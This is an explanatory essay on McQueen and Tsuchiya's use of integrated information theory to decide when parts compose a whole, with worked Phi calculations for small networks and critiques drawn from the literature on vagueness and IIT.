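# Kelvin McQueen and Naotsugu Tsuchiya on integrated information as the condition for parts to form a whole

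## The question of when parts form a whole

A central problem in mereology, the study of parts and wholes, is when several things make up one further thing. In *When do parts form wholes?* (2023), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen of Chapman University and the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya of Monash University take an answer from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness founded by Giulio Tononi. IIT holds that consciousness belongs to systems whose causal power over themselves is maximally irreducible to that of their parts. It includes a mathematical measure of how far a system as a whole constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. McQueen and Tsuchiya use this measure to decide which wholes exist, and they stay neutral on whether it also measures consciousness.

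McQueen and Tsuchiya's first example is the H₂O molecule. By common sense, it is a fourth object, in addition to its oxygen atom and two hydrogen atoms. It is less obvious whether the two hydrogen atoms make up something without the oxygen. Hardly anyone would say, before doing philosophy, that a water molecule on Earth and a quark at the centre of the Sun together make up an object. An answer to the composition question would be a general rule for deciding whether the parts form a whole in such cases.

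Peter van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, called this the "special" composition question to distinguish it from the harder question of what composition is. He drew a comparison with arithmetic, where someone could know that a number has a reciprocal if and only if it is not zero, without knowing what a reciprocal is. Similarly, we might have a rule for when things compose something without knowing what composition is.

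McQueen and Tsuchiya follow van Inwagen's later book, *Material Beings* (1990), in leaving *part* undefined and using it to define the other terms. "The xs" stands for some things, however many there are.

- x is a **proper part** of y if x is a part of y and x is not identical to y.
- x **overlaps** y if some z is a part of both.
- y is a **sum** of the xs if each of them is a part of y and y has no part that lies wholly outside them, that is, no part that overlaps none of them.
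- The xs **compose** y if y is a sum of the xs and no two of the xs overlap.

In this usage, everything is a part of itself, but never a proper part. The last definition prevents double counting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* gives the example of a pearl necklace. The pearls compose the necklace, and so do the atoms, but the pearls and the atoms together do not, because each pearl overlaps its own atoms.

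Taken literally, the ban on overlap implies that the three atoms of a water molecule cannot compose it. McQueen and Tsuchiya illustrate overlap with the covalent bond, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons and so have a part in common, and the bonds inside a water molecule are covalent. They do not mention this problem, but it barely weakens their argument, since they could restate the example in terms of nuclei and electrons.

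In these terms, the exact question is what individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions any xs must meet to compose an object.

### Never, always, or sometimes

Nihilism is the view that some non-overlapping xs compose an object if and only if there is just one of them. The final clause is needed because each thing trivially composes itself. Nihilists deny that two or more things ever compose anything, so they hold that only simples exist, which are things with no parts other than themselves. McQueen and Tsuchiya trace the view back to Democritus, who held that there was nothing but atoms in the void. Universalism is the opposite view, that any non-overlapping xs compose something. A universalist accepts that there are water molecules, and also that there is an object made up of a coffee mug and the King of England.

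In a world with two simples, the nihilist counts two things and the universalist counts three: each simple and the object they compose. With three simples the universalist counts seven objects, and with *n* simples 2ⁿ − 1, provided that the same things never compose two objects at once. Some universalists reply that a sum is nothing over and above its parts. Markosian (2008), in *Restricted Composition*, uses a case like this against them. The third object adds no new matter, but "two" and "three" are still different answers to how many things there are.

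Van Inwagen objects to nihilism on the grounds that he and his readers exist and are not simples. Against universalism, he supposes that the atoms that composed him ten years ago all still exist and that none of them is now in his body. If universalism is true, they compose something today, presumably a thin shell of scattered atoms about eight thousand miles across. Universalists hold that the arrangement of things is irrelevant to whether they compose an object, and van Inwagen thinks it would then be arbitrary to let arrangement decide *which* object they compose. So the same atoms must always compose the same object. Since those atoms composed van Inwagen ten years ago, universalism would imply that he is now the shell.

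Markosian's argument openly assumes that people are three-dimensional and persist whole from one time to another. Many universalists hold instead that a person extends through time and has temporal parts. On that view, the person and the scattered object only shared a temporal part. Markosian considers it a further disadvantage of universalism that anyone who accepts it must also accept temporal parts.

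Most people start from restrictionism, the view that things compose something only under certain conditions. They believe that iron girders make up the Eiffel Tower and limestone blocks make up the Great Pyramid, but that nothing has just the tower and the pyramid as its parts. Yet Korman and Carmichael (2016) report in *Composition* that the debate has been dominated by the two extreme views, universalism, on which things always compose something, and nihilism, on which they never do. One reason is that defenders of these views have ways of reconciling them with common sense. A person who looks in the fridge and says "there is no beer" is talking only about the fridge, and a universalist can say that people who deny that tower-pyramids exist are likewise talking only about familiar kinds of thing. Another reason is that it has proved very hard to state a rule that yields the objects people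 ordinarily believe in.

### Contact and fastening

The obvious first answer is that things compose an object if and only if they are in contact, either directly or through a chain of touching things. Water is a counterexample, because the oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom in an H₂O molecule are about 95.84 picometres apart and so, strictly speaking, do not touch. McQueen and Tsuchiya doubt that any two particles literally touch, in which case the rule implies nihilism. Van Inwagen adds that the notion of contact makes no sense for things as small as protons. The rule also produces too many objects at the human scale, since two people would create a new object by shaking hands and destroy it by letting go.

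If parts only had to be close enough together to form a whole, any exact distance would look arbitrary, and a vague one would leave some cases with no definite answer as to whether the whole exists.

Another possible answer is that parts form a whole when they are fastened together, but van Inwagen rejects it. He counts two touching objects as fastened if only a few of the ways of pushing or pulling on them would separate them without damage. A nut on a bolt meets this condition, but so do two people whose fingers become paralysed during a handshake, and he thinks it plain that they don't form a third object. He concludes the same about stronger bonds, such as when the two people's hands are glued together or when a surgeon joins twin sisters at the wrist so perfectly that no boundary remains. McQueen and Tsuchiya object that gravity fastens all massive objects to one another to some degree,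 so the rule leads to universalism unless it includes a threshold, and any particular threshold looks ad hoc.

These counterexamples rest on intuition. Van Inwagen admits that he cannot prove that the handshake creates nothing, because he knows of no premise more plausible than that conclusion. He allows that some things may begin to compose an object at the moment they become fastened, but claims that the fastening cannot be the whole explanation. Chad Carmichael has tried to complete the explanation with a two-part rule: bonding is enough for lump-like things such as bricks, while things such as organisms must take part in an event that unifies them. This rule accounts for the handshake case, but McQueen and Tsuchiya find "lump-like", "bonded" and "sufficient unity" much too imprecise.

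### Life and consciousness

McQueen and Tsuchiya see more promise in two restrictions that look past how things are joined, to what they do. The first is van Inwagen's own, from *Material Beings*, which they summarise in this way:

1. Nothing is a composite unless it maintains itself.
2. Nothing maintains itself unless it is alive.
3. Therefore, every composite is alive.

In van Inwagen's formulation, some things compose an object if and only if their activity constitutes a life or there is only one of them. The second clause allows for simples, since living things seem to have non-living parts. According to the notes *More van Inwagen (2001)*, a life is a self-maintaining event that is "jealous", meaning that the activity of the same things never constitutes two lives at once. The paralysed handshakers pose no problem for this view, because they go on living two lives and do not begin a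 third.

Nolan (2010), in *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen's Material Beings*, lists cups, clouds, mountains, planets, benzene molecules and even brains among the things that do not exist on van Inwagen's view. He observes that hardly any metaphysicians accept this conclusion. McQueen and Tsuchiya consider the absence of water molecules a counterexample, but their main objection concerns the key terms, "life" and "self-maintenance". Biologists and philosophers have tried and failed for decades to define self-maintenance. If "life" has borderline cases, and a thing exists only if it is alive, then in some cases there is no fact of the matter about whether something exists.

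The second restriction comes from Trenton Merricks's *Objects and Persons* (2001). McQueen and Tsuchiya give it the same shape:

1. Nothing is a composite unless it is causally irreducible.
2. Nothing is causally irreducible unless it is conscious.
3. Therefore, every composite is conscious.

A thing is causally irreducible if it has causal powers beyond those of its simple parts. To support the first premise, Merricks (2003), in *Précis of Objects and Persons*, considers a baseball. Whatever a baseball causes, its atoms, acting together, also cause, and the ball makes no difference to whether they do. If the ball existed, each of its effects would therefore have a second, superfluous cause. Merricks thinks we should not believe in so much duplication unless we have to, and concludes that there are no baseballs, only atoms arranged as if they composed one.

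Sider (2003), in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination?*, sees nothing wrong with the ball and its atoms both causing the window to break. It would be an astonishing coincidence if two independent gunmen were behind every shooting, but a ball and its atoms are not independent, because if the atoms are arranged that way, there has to be a ball. Sider grants that we do not need the ball to explain the broken window. This removes a reason for believing in baseballs but does not show that there are none.

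Merricks defends the second premise with a thought experiment about losing a finger. All of Merricks's atoms except those in the left index finger do not now compose a conscious being, or else there would be two conscious beings in Merricks's chair. If the finger were annihilated and nothing else changed, the remaining atoms would compose a conscious being, even though their arrangement would be the same as before. So the arrangement of atoms does not determine whether they compose one. Merricks also holds that being conscious is intrinsic, a matter of how a thing is in itself, so the surroundings cannot determine it either. Conscious beings then have properties that the microphysical facts do not determine, and Merricks argues that these properties let them cause things that their atoms do not already cause.

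Most critics resist this step. McQueen and Tsuchiya object that it has no experimental support and rests on a strong form of mind–body dualism that many philosophers find unpersuasive. Dorr (2002), in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, argues that physicists have explained a great many events by microphysical causes alone, and that there is no evidence that an atom behaves differently when it is part of a conscious being. Merricks (2003), in *Replies*, answers that if consciousness causes physical events and the atoms do not determine consciousness, it would be a staggering coincidence for all those events to have sufficient microphysical causes as well. That may be right, but the reply depends entirely on that condition, which brings us back to the case of the finger.

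Dorr defends Sider's alternative explanation of the finger case, on which a thing is conscious only if it has a certain intrinsic property and is not a proper part of something else that has it. The atoms outside the finger do not compose a conscious being at first because they belong to something larger that has the property, so the explanation does not need dualism. IIT has a similar rule, but the amount of integrated information, rather than size, determines which candidate is conscious. McQueen and Tsuchiya could therefore hardly rely on the finger argument, and they do not.

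McQueen and Tsuchiya's summary of Merricks is also a little too strong. Merricks believes that baseballs and statues would be causally redundant, but he is agnostic about whether some non-conscious composites have causal powers of their own. This matters because McQueen and Tsuchiya want to allow for wholes that are not conscious. Both syllogisms, even if sound, establish only a necessary condition for composition, while an answer to the composition question must give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. If only living things are composites, it does not follow that the parts of every living thing compose something.

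McQueen and Tsuchiya add the other direction by restating each view as an "if and only if", and they replace life or consciousness with self-maintenance or causal irreducibility as the condition. They then turn to IIT to make both conditions precise, using integrated information for causal irreducibility and, for self-maintenance, feedback, in which what a unit does comes back to affect it.

### Two tests for a restriction

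The proposals so far fail in two ways, and McQueen and Tsuchiya turn each into a test. First, a restriction on when parts form a whole must not leave it vague what exists. Ordinary vagueness is harmless. If there is no answer to whether a man of five feet eleven and a half is tall, that is because the word "tall" is vague. Van Inwagen shows why existence is different. Suppose that nothing exists but two one-foot cubes, and that they drift together until they are a borderline case of contact. If things form a whole exactly when they touch, then nothing settles whether there is anything larger than a one-foot cube. The vagueness cannot come from the phrase "larger than a one-foot cube", because the object that the cubes would compose would definitely be larger. It must be unsettled whether that object exists at all. David Lewis and Theodore Sider developed this worry into a general argument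 against every restriction.

Second, a restriction on composition must have acceptable implications for particular cases. McQueen and Tsuchiya do not require it to match everyone's intuitions, but respect for ordinary judgement is a large part of the motive for restricting composition, so the restriction should make good sense of a range of hard cases. Their examples include water molecules, lakes, classrooms, forests, flocks of starlings, the internet, and tables and chairs.

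## How integrated information picks out wholes and their parts

McQueen and Tsuchiya make Merricks's notion of causal irreducibility measurable. We can calculate how far a system's present state narrows down its own previous and next states. We then cut the system into parts and repeat the calculation. The information lost in the cut is integrated information, Φ, and a system with zero Φ is nothing beyond its parts. An ordinary physical network can have positive Φ, so this version of causal irreducibility does not need Merricks's dualism.

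The calculation requires a network of units, each with a small number of possible states, and rules for how the units affect one another from one step to the next.

### Two units that swap states

The simplest example has two units, A and B. Each can be 0 or 1, and at every step each takes the state the other just had. Currently, A is 1 and B is 0. McQueen and Tsuchiya first work through the example in IIT 2.0, an early version of the theory with simpler arithmetic.

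The pair has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Because the units swap, only 01 can have come just before the present state, and only 01 can come next. The present state therefore reduces four possible pasts to one, and four possible futures to one. In bits, the information it carries in each direction is

inf(AB) = log₂(4) − log₂(1) = 2.

Now suppose we replace the connections between A and B with random noise. A's next state depended entirely on B, so A's present state alone reveals nothing about what A was or will be. The same goes for B. Hence

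Φ(AB) = inf(AB) − (inf(A) + inf(B)) = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2.

The cut destroys all the information, and McQueen and Tsuchiya conclude that AB exists as a whole.

Next, add a second pair, C and D, which swap states with each other but have no connection to A or B. The four units have sixteen possible states, and the present one again leaves a single past and a single future, so inf(ABCD) = log₂(16) − log₂(1) = 4 bits. But AB accounts for two of these bits and CD for the other two:

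Φ(ABCD) = 4 − (2 + 2) = 0.

So there is no such whole as ABCD. This result depends on where we cut. Separating all four units from one another would lose all four bits, but IIT uses the cut that makes the least difference, on the principle that a system is only as unified as its weakest point. Here that is the cut between the two pairs, which loses no bits.

Both examples appear, with the same totals of two and four bits, in Balduzzi and Tononi's *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), the paper behind IIT 2.0. Balduzzi and Tononi measure only information about the past. McQueen and Tsuchiya also include information about the future, as later versions of the theory do.

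### Feedback in place of self-maintenance

A and B form a loop, since what A does to B influences what B then does to A. To show why this feedback matters, McQueen and Tsuchiya describe a second pair, AB*, which is the same except that B does not affect A. Something outside the pair must then determine A's state, and B affects only things outside the pair. The pair makes no causal difference to itself, so they argue that it cannot maintain itself over time and should not count as a whole.

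In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out IIT 3.0, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) use the analogy of a company board. The board affects an employee who transcribes a recording of its meeting. But if the employee cannot give feedback, the board cannot know that the employee exists, and the employee is not an integral part of it. IIT 3.0 captures this by cutting connections in one direction at a time. AB* has no connection from B to A, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero, whereas in AB a cut in either direction breaks the loop.

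IIT 2.0 has no such rule. Balduzzi and Tononi report that feedforward networks, which have no loops, can have high integrated information, although they produce it inefficiently. By their method, AB* would score one bit, because B's present state indicates A's state one step earlier, which halves the number of possible pasts, and neither unit provides this information by itself. The case against AB* therefore depends on the later version of the theory, although McQueen and Tsuchiya present that case alongside calculations from the earlier version.

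Feedback is also a much weaker condition than self-maintenance. McQueen and Tsuchiya say only that it "seems important" to self-maintenance, and A and B can swap states forever without either one repairing or protecting the other. But relying on feedback gives McQueen and Tsuchiya a precise condition that non-living things can meet. It also helps them estimate which systems maximise Φ. Exact calculations usually require software even for objects with a few units, and are not feasible for people, trees or planets. Since more feedback makes a system more likely to maximise Φ, they look for the scale at which feedback is most common.

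### Exclusion

If we now connect A with C and B with D so that Φ(ABCD) is above zero, AB may still have positive Φ, and so may many other combinations. A candidate object is any collection of things that a universalist would recognise as an object. Under IIT's exclusion rule, among candidates that overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is a *complex*.

McQueen and Tsuchiya describe three ways in which ABCD could lose, despite its positive Φ:

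- One of its own parts has more, for example if Φ(AB) > Φ(ABCD).
- Something larger has more, such as an eight-unit system ABCDEFGH that contains it.
- Something that shares only some of its units has more, such as CDEF.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, give an example with eight units, using the measure from IIT 4.0. Five of the units, A to E, are strongly connected in a ring. Adding these units one at a time increases the group's information about itself at each step, but its integrated information stays low for the first four because there is always a weak place to cut. It rises substantially only when the fifth unit closes the ring, and falls again if any of the other three units is added. The ring is a complex because its integrated information, 0.12, is higher than that of any group that shares units with it, such as CDE, which lies inside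 it, ABCDEG, which contains it, and ABH, which partly overlaps it. The other two complexes are the single unit F, at 0.49, and the pair GH, at 0.06.

A candidate can thus qualify as a whole with a very low score if its rivals score lower. In an example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), a system of three units scores 0.13 and does not qualify, because a pair of its units scores 0.17 on its own. Comparing scores lets McQueen and Tsuchiya avoid the arbitrary threshold that they object to in the proposals about closeness and fastening. But it also means that whether something exists depends on its rivals. New connections among E, F, G and H could cause ABCD to go out of existence if they gave the larger system more Φ than ABCD.

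McQueen and Tsuchiya's wording of the rule also needs a correction. They require a whole to have more Φ than *any* overlapping candidate. Suppose four units, A to D, are arranged in a row, and AB scores 3, BC scores 2, CD scores 1 and every other candidate scores less. AB exists, and it excludes BC. Taken literally, the rule also excludes CD, because CD overlaps BC and scores lower, even though BC does not exist. Albantakis and colleagues avoid this by searching in rounds. They find the highest-scoring system, set its units aside, and search again among the rest, so CD exists. This procedure also needs a rule for ties. In Marshall and colleagues' version, overlapping systems that tie for the highest score exclude each other.

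### The Φ-restriction

Exclusion alone would leave every whole with too few parts. If ABCDEFGH is a complex, then AB, CDE and every other group within it are excluded because they overlap a complex with higher Φ. The only proper parts left are the eight units we assumed at the start. McQueen and Tsuchiya point out that under IIT 2.0, the region of the brain that maximises Φ would have only simples as proper parts, so it would contain no neurons, molecules or atoms.

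They solve this with a second quantity from IIT 3.0, φ (small phi), which measures the integrated information of a part or group of parts relative to the system it belongs to. Their answer to the composition question, the **Φ-restriction**, is that some non-overlapping xs compose an object if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. They are a complex, meaning a local maximum of Φ.
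2. Their φ relative to some complex is above zero.

The second clause allows wholes to have composite parts, although a complex is never itself a proper part of anything. Composite parts are possible because, as Oizumi and colleagues explain, exclusion does not apply between the groups within a complex, since different groups can have different causal roles there. Their example is a complex of three logic gates, A, B and C. All seven possible groups, counting single gates and the full set, have positive φ except AC, because what A and C do together reduces to what each does separately. On the Φ-restriction, AB and BC are therefore both objects, even though they share a gate, but AC is not.

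### The swapping pair in IIT 3.0

In an appendix, McQueen and Tsuchiya apply IIT 3.0 to A and B, assuming that nothing else exists. This involves calculating what each part does to the rest of the system as well as what the system does as a whole. For each part, they find the set of units on which it has the greatest irreducible effect, out of every set it might affect. They do the same for causes.

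Unit A could affect itself, B, or the two together. It has no effect on its own next state, and its effect on the two together counts as zero because cutting A off from itself changes nothing. Its only effect is therefore on B. A's state makes B's next state certain, but if the connection is cut, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. IIT 3.0 measures the difference between these two distributions with the "earth mover's distance", which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. Here half the probability moves one step, so the distance is 0.5. A's cause is also B, again with a value of 0.5. A unit's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect values, so A has φ = 0.5. By symmetry, so does B, and both units exist as parts.

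To test whether the pair is a part of itself, we ask whether A and B jointly do anything within the system that they do not do separately. A determines only B's next state, and B determines only A's. We can separate these influences without losing anything, so the pair has φ = 0, and McQueen and Tsuchiya conclude that it does not exist as a part.

**The pair as a whole.** Finally, we cut the system in one direction, say from A to B. A now has no effect and B has no cause. Because φ is the smaller of the two values, it falls to zero for both units, and it was already zero for the pair. Φ measures how much the cut has changed. For each unit, the distance between its original cause distribution and complete uncertainty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Weighted by the unit's φ of 0.5, this gives 0.25. Its effect contributes another 0.25. With two units, the total is

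Φ(AB) = 4 × 0.25 = 1.

So the whole exists, with one unit of Φ instead of the two it had under IIT 2.0. In the earlier case of two unconnected pairs, a nihilist counts four objects and a universalist counts fifteen. The Φ-restriction yields six: the four units and the two pairs.

### How later versions changed the contest

IIT 3.0 uses Φ both to select among candidate systems and to measure how much integrated information the selected system has. IIT 4.0 selects among candidates with a new quantity, φ_s, which measures how far the system as a whole specifies its own cause and effect across its weakest cut, and equals the smaller of the two values. One then calculates Φ for the selected system by adding up the integrated information of its internal causal structure. φ_s and Φ can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues describe two three-unit systems that both have a φ_s of 2, but one has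 a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. Updating the Φ-restriction to IIT 4.0 would mean replacing Φ with φ_s in its first clause.

Revising the theory can change which systems count as wholes. In a more recent revision, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if its present state leaves more than one possibility open. They therefore add a measure of these alternatives, which φ_s can never exceed and which is zero for a perfectly deterministic system. They do not discuss McQueen and Tsuchiya's swapping pair, but it is perfectly deterministic, so by the new formulas its φ_s is zero and the "simplest composite" is not a composite. If each unit copied the other correctly only nine times out of ten, the pair's φ_s would be about 0.3 and it would count as a composite again. On Mayner and colleagues' view, a nearly deterministic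 world could still contain large wholes, because a system can have alternatives at a large scale even when its microscopic workings leave almost none.

### Analysis: does the definition work?

Comparing the Φ-restriction with McQueen and Tsuchiya's definitions and with the details of IIT raises the following difficulties, which they do not discuss.

The mildest conflict arises because the pair AB has zero φ as a part. In McQueen and Tsuchiya's mereology, everything is a part of itself. If positive φ is what makes something a part of a complex, then AB is not a part of itself, whereas the complex of three logic gates is. AB still exists under the first clause, so the conflict is only about parthood. They could remove it by using φ as a test for *proper* parts and keeping it true by definition that everything is a part of itself.

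Simples raise a harder problem, because the Φ-restriction lacks the clause by which van Inwagen's rule allows for them. In IIT 3.0 a single unit cannot be divided, so it cannot be a complex. It can exist only by having positive φ within a larger complex. The two units of AB* have none, which implies that they do not exist. McQueen and Tsuchiya seem to accept this, since they write that the one-way system in their appendix has "no existence whatsoever" at any level. Yet elsewhere they assume that the units exist when they ask what the units compose, and by their definitions any single thing composes itself. Restoring van Inwagen's clause would solve this problem. IIT 4.0 partly solves it by allowing a single unit to be a complex if it acts on itself, as F does in Marshall and colleagues' example.

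Similarly, a group can have integrated information that its members individually lack. Suppose that A and B affect the rest of a complex only through a gate that switches on when their states differ. If B's state is unknown, the gate is equally likely to be on or off whatever A's state is, so A has no effect by itself, and neither does B. Together they determine whether the gate switches on. If they also have an irreducible joint cause, the pair has positive φ while each unit has zero. Under the Φ-restriction, A and B would then compose an object, but neither would count as an object itself.

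The second clause also may not give the brain all the parts it was meant to restore. IIT applies exclusion to levels of detail as well as to sets of units, so a complex has units of only one size, the size that gives it the most integrated information. If the units of the brain's complex are neurons, then neurons and groups of neurons can have φ relative to it, but the molecules inside a neuron cannot, because they are not units of the complex. If the units are simples, a molecule or neuron can be a part, but only if the simples that make it up have positive φ as a group. McQueen and Tsuchiya give no calculation or estimate to show that they do.

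Finally, the second clause may count too many groups as objects. The definition of φ does not require the members of a group to be near each other. Two neurons at opposite ends of the cortex would compose an object if they had a joint cause and a joint effect that did not reduce to their separate ones. A complex of *n* units could contain up to 2ⁿ − 1 objects, which is as many as a universalist would count there, and the three logic gates yield six of a possible seven. McQueen and Tsuchiya could consistently reply that their criterion was always causal role and that distance is irrelevant. But common sense recognises no object made of two distant neurons, and they reject other proposals for producing objects of that kind. They could not easily fix this by applying exclusion to parts as well, because a neuron overlaps each of its molecules, and only one of the two could then count as an object.

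## Testing the proposal on vagueness and on ordinary things

### The argument from vagueness

David Lewis gave an argument against every restriction on composition in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), and Theodore Sider developed it in *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001). Suppose that some planks compose a raft when they are lashed together, but compose nothing when they are scattered across an ocean. Between these two cases we can imagine a long series of others, each differing from the next by a hair's breadth. In outline, Sider's version has three premises:

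1. If things compose an object in some cases and not in others, then a series of tiny steps leads from a case of composition to a case without it.
2. No such series has a sharp cut-off, where the parts definitely compose something in one case and definitely do not in the next.
3. In every case, the parts either definitely compose something or definitely do not.

Every case in the series has a definite answer, according to the third premise. The answers differ at the two ends, so they must change between two neighbouring cases, which the second premise rules out. Things therefore compose something either always or never.

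The second premise is plausible because moving a plank by a nanometre seems too slight a change to create or destroy an object. Sider defends the third premise with an argument about counting. In a world with finitely many things, we can say exactly how many there are using only logical words such as "not", "there is" and "is identical to". If it were unsettled whether the planks composed something, the number of things would be unsettled too, and one of these words would have to be vague, which Sider denies.

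Lewis concluded that anyone who restricts composition faces a dilemma. A vague restriction makes existence vague, but a precise one will not fit the intuitions that made people want a restriction.

McQueen and Tsuchiya choose precision, so they reject the second premise. Suppose some connections between the two swapping pairs, AB and CD, gradually get stronger. At first the weakest cut lies between the pairs and Φ(ABCD) is low. If Φ(ABCD) rises until it exceeds the Φ of every overlapping candidate, ABCD begins to exist at exactly that point.

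### Is the cut-off principled?

A rule that parts form a whole when they are less than 2.7 centimetres apart would also be precise, but its arbitrary cutoff would make it hard to believe. The Φ-restriction needs no cutoff, because a candidate only has to have more Φ than the candidates competing for the same units. IIT 4.0 also offers a reason why the candidate with the most Φ should be the one that exists, which Albantakis and colleagues call the principle of maximal existence. It says that, among competing candidates, what exists is what exists the most. They present this as a good explanation and do not claim to prove it.

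The winner still depends on how we measure integrated information. Hanson and Walker (2023) point out in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* that IIT 2.0 and IIT 3.0 measure the distance between probability distributions very differently, which can lead to qualitatively different predictions for the same system. The result changes even for the swapping pair, which is a whole under IIT 2.0 and 3.0 but not under the 2026 revision by Mayner, Marshall and Tononi.

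This disagreement does not itself make existence vague. If one formula is correct, there is a fact about which wholes exist, whatever theorists believe. But if nothing makes one formula correct, the cut-off is as arbitrary as a cut-off of 2.7 centimetres.

IIT answers by deriving the formula from the essential properties of experience. Albantakis and colleagues report that the measure in IIT 4.0 is the only one that meets three requirements, one of which is that it is zero if and only if the system makes no difference. They add that these requirements can also be justified independently of consciousness. McQueen and Tsuchiya would need that justification, since they are neutral on whether Φ has anything to do with consciousness.

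They would need one for exclusion too. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, examines the version of exclusion on which each part has only one cause. Proponents of IIT had defended this by a principle of parsimony, that we should not multiply causes beyond necessity. Moon replies that parsimony favours having few causes but does not limit us to one. Moon's own defence is that a part with two causes would contribute to the same experience twice, as if one spot in the visual field were both red and blue. That argument doesn't help someone who wants exclusion only as a rule about what exists.

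### Systems with no value of Φ, or too many

The time it takes to calculate Φ grows faster than exponentially with the number of units, so nobody can calculate it for a lake. This does not make it vague whether the lake exists, because the lake could have a definite Φ that we will never know, just as it contains a definite number of molecules. An undefined Φ is a much more serious problem, because then the Φ-restriction does not determine whether the lake exists.

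Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, keep these two problems apart and describe three ways in which IIT 3.0 leaves Φ undefined:

- **Distance between states.** The earth mover's distance depends on how far apart any two states are. If every unit is 0 or 1, we can count the units that differ. If units have more than two states, there are several reasonable distances and no established reason to prefer one.
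- **Unlimited states.** The calculation starts by treating all states as equally likely. This is impossible for a quantity with no definite upper and lower limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.
- **Memory.** The present state has to settle the probabilities of the next one without any help from earlier states. Systems like this are called Markovian, and brains are not Markovian at many of the levels at which scientists describe them.

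Barrett and Mediano illustrate the last two problems with a number that randomly goes up or down by one at each step. Suppose we record only whether the number is above some threshold. If it is, the chance that it will still be above the threshold at the next step depends on how far above it is now. We have not recorded that distance, and we cannot treat all possible distances as equally likely because there are infinitely many. IIT requires finding the highest Φ over every way of describing a system, so one description like this is enough to leave the system's Φ undefined.

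McQueen and Tsuchiya cite this work and concede that IIT 3.0 covers only classical Markovian networks of discrete units, but they reply that IIT is a work in progress and that other researchers have already extended it to quantum networks. They think the biggest challenge may be extending it to continuous systems, which is pressing if physics ultimately describes the world in terms of continuous fields. They do not try to solve this, and for their everyday examples they assume that we can divide matter into discrete units, such as portions of water in a lake.

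The problem remains in IIT 4.0. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that the theory still gives no result for brains, and that nobody has applied its full procedure to a realistic model of any physical system. McQueen and Tsuchiya are right that their rule removes all vagueness for some networks, and that no rival based on fastening or life does as much. But Lewis and Sider's argument is about what exists in the actual world, and until someone extends the theory, McQueen and Tsuchiya can't use the Φ-restriction to answer it for any real object.

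Even for small networks of the right kind, IIT 3.0 can give a single system several values of Φ. Several causes of a part can tie for the highest φ, and the choice between them affects the Φ of the whole. Hanson and Walker wrote a program that tries every choice. For an AND gate and an OR gate connected to each other, it found 83 equally valid values of Φ, including zero. On the Φ-restriction, the pair would both exist and not exist. Of ten systems with published values, three had zero among their possible values, and only one, a pair of units that copy each other, had a unique value, which was 1. This pair appears to be McQueen and Tsuchiya's swapping pair, so their worked example happens to avoid a problem that affected the other nine systems.

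Researchers have proposed choosing the tied cause with the most units or the one with the fewest, but tied causes are often the same size. Moon proposes choosing none of them, because removing any one would leave φ unchanged. Hanson and Walker object that this gives the AND–OR pair a Φ of zero, although both gates clearly combine information from different inputs.

IIT 4.0 largely avoids the problem in identifying complexes, because it compares systems by φ_s, which does not depend on the causes of the parts. Marshall and colleagues explain that if two states tie as the cause or effect of a whole system, the theory uses the one that gives the higher φ_s, and if both give the same φ_s, the choice does not matter. Two overlapping systems can still tie. Marshall and colleagues then exclude both, while Albantakis and colleagues select the next best untied system. Both rules are precise, but strangely,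 if AB and BC tie exactly for first place, neither exists, and strengthening AB even slightly would bring it into existence.

### A ring of any size

Software can do the exact calculation only for networks of up to roughly a dozen units. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proves a theorem about arbitrarily large networks. N units, each 0 or 1, form a ring. At every step, each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and the next two units clockwise, so it becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Mayeux proves that if N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring is a complex in every state. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the full proof.

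According to the theorem, φ_s is above 4 for the whole ring and below 4 for every proper part. The proof shows only that the ring's φ_s is at least 4, but this is still enough to exceed the value for every proper part.

The proof works by counting the units that lose an input when we cut the ring. When every unit is 1, φ_s is the number of units damaged by the weakest cut, where weakness is relative to how many connections a cut of that shape could sever. Mayeux shows that a certain cut into three arcs is weaker than any cut that damages three units or fewer, so the weakest cut must damage at least four. If even one unit is missing, there is a gap in the ring, and we can divide the remaining units in a way that damages only one. For a part with *m* units, it follows that

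φ_s ≤ 4*m*/(*m* + 1) < 4.

The theorem shows that a system can have an exact, known answer even when it is far too large to calculate by brute force. It also implies that a device as simple as a ring of a billion units, each taking input from only three, would be a single object, provided that nothing outside the ring competes with it.

Mayeux's results also imply that in a ring of eight units that are all 1, exactly 41 groups have positive φ: every run of three to seven neighbouring units, and the ring itself. No single unit or pair has positive φ. Applied to this ring, the Φ-restriction has the odd result that the 41 groups are objects but the eight units are not, unless we add a clause that lets simples exist.

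The ring is also perfectly deterministic. Under Mayner, Marshall and Tononi's revision its φ_s would be zero, and it would not be a whole at any size.

### Molecules, lakes, classrooms, forests and flocks

McQueen and Tsuchiya rely on estimates of feedback for the everyday cases in their second test. By the standard of Barrett and colleagues, feedback is a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, because there is no limit on how much the two can differ.

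McQueen and Tsuchiya call it a difficult empirical question whether the atoms in a water molecule give each other feedback. They suspect that an isolated molecule has a little Φ "and so is a complex", and that a molecule in a lake has a little φ, so it exists in both cases. Their inference about the isolated molecule leaves out their exclusion rule, which also requires the molecule to have more Φ than anything that overlaps it. That includes the oxygen atom, whose nucleus and electrons might be more integrated with one another than with the two hydrogens.

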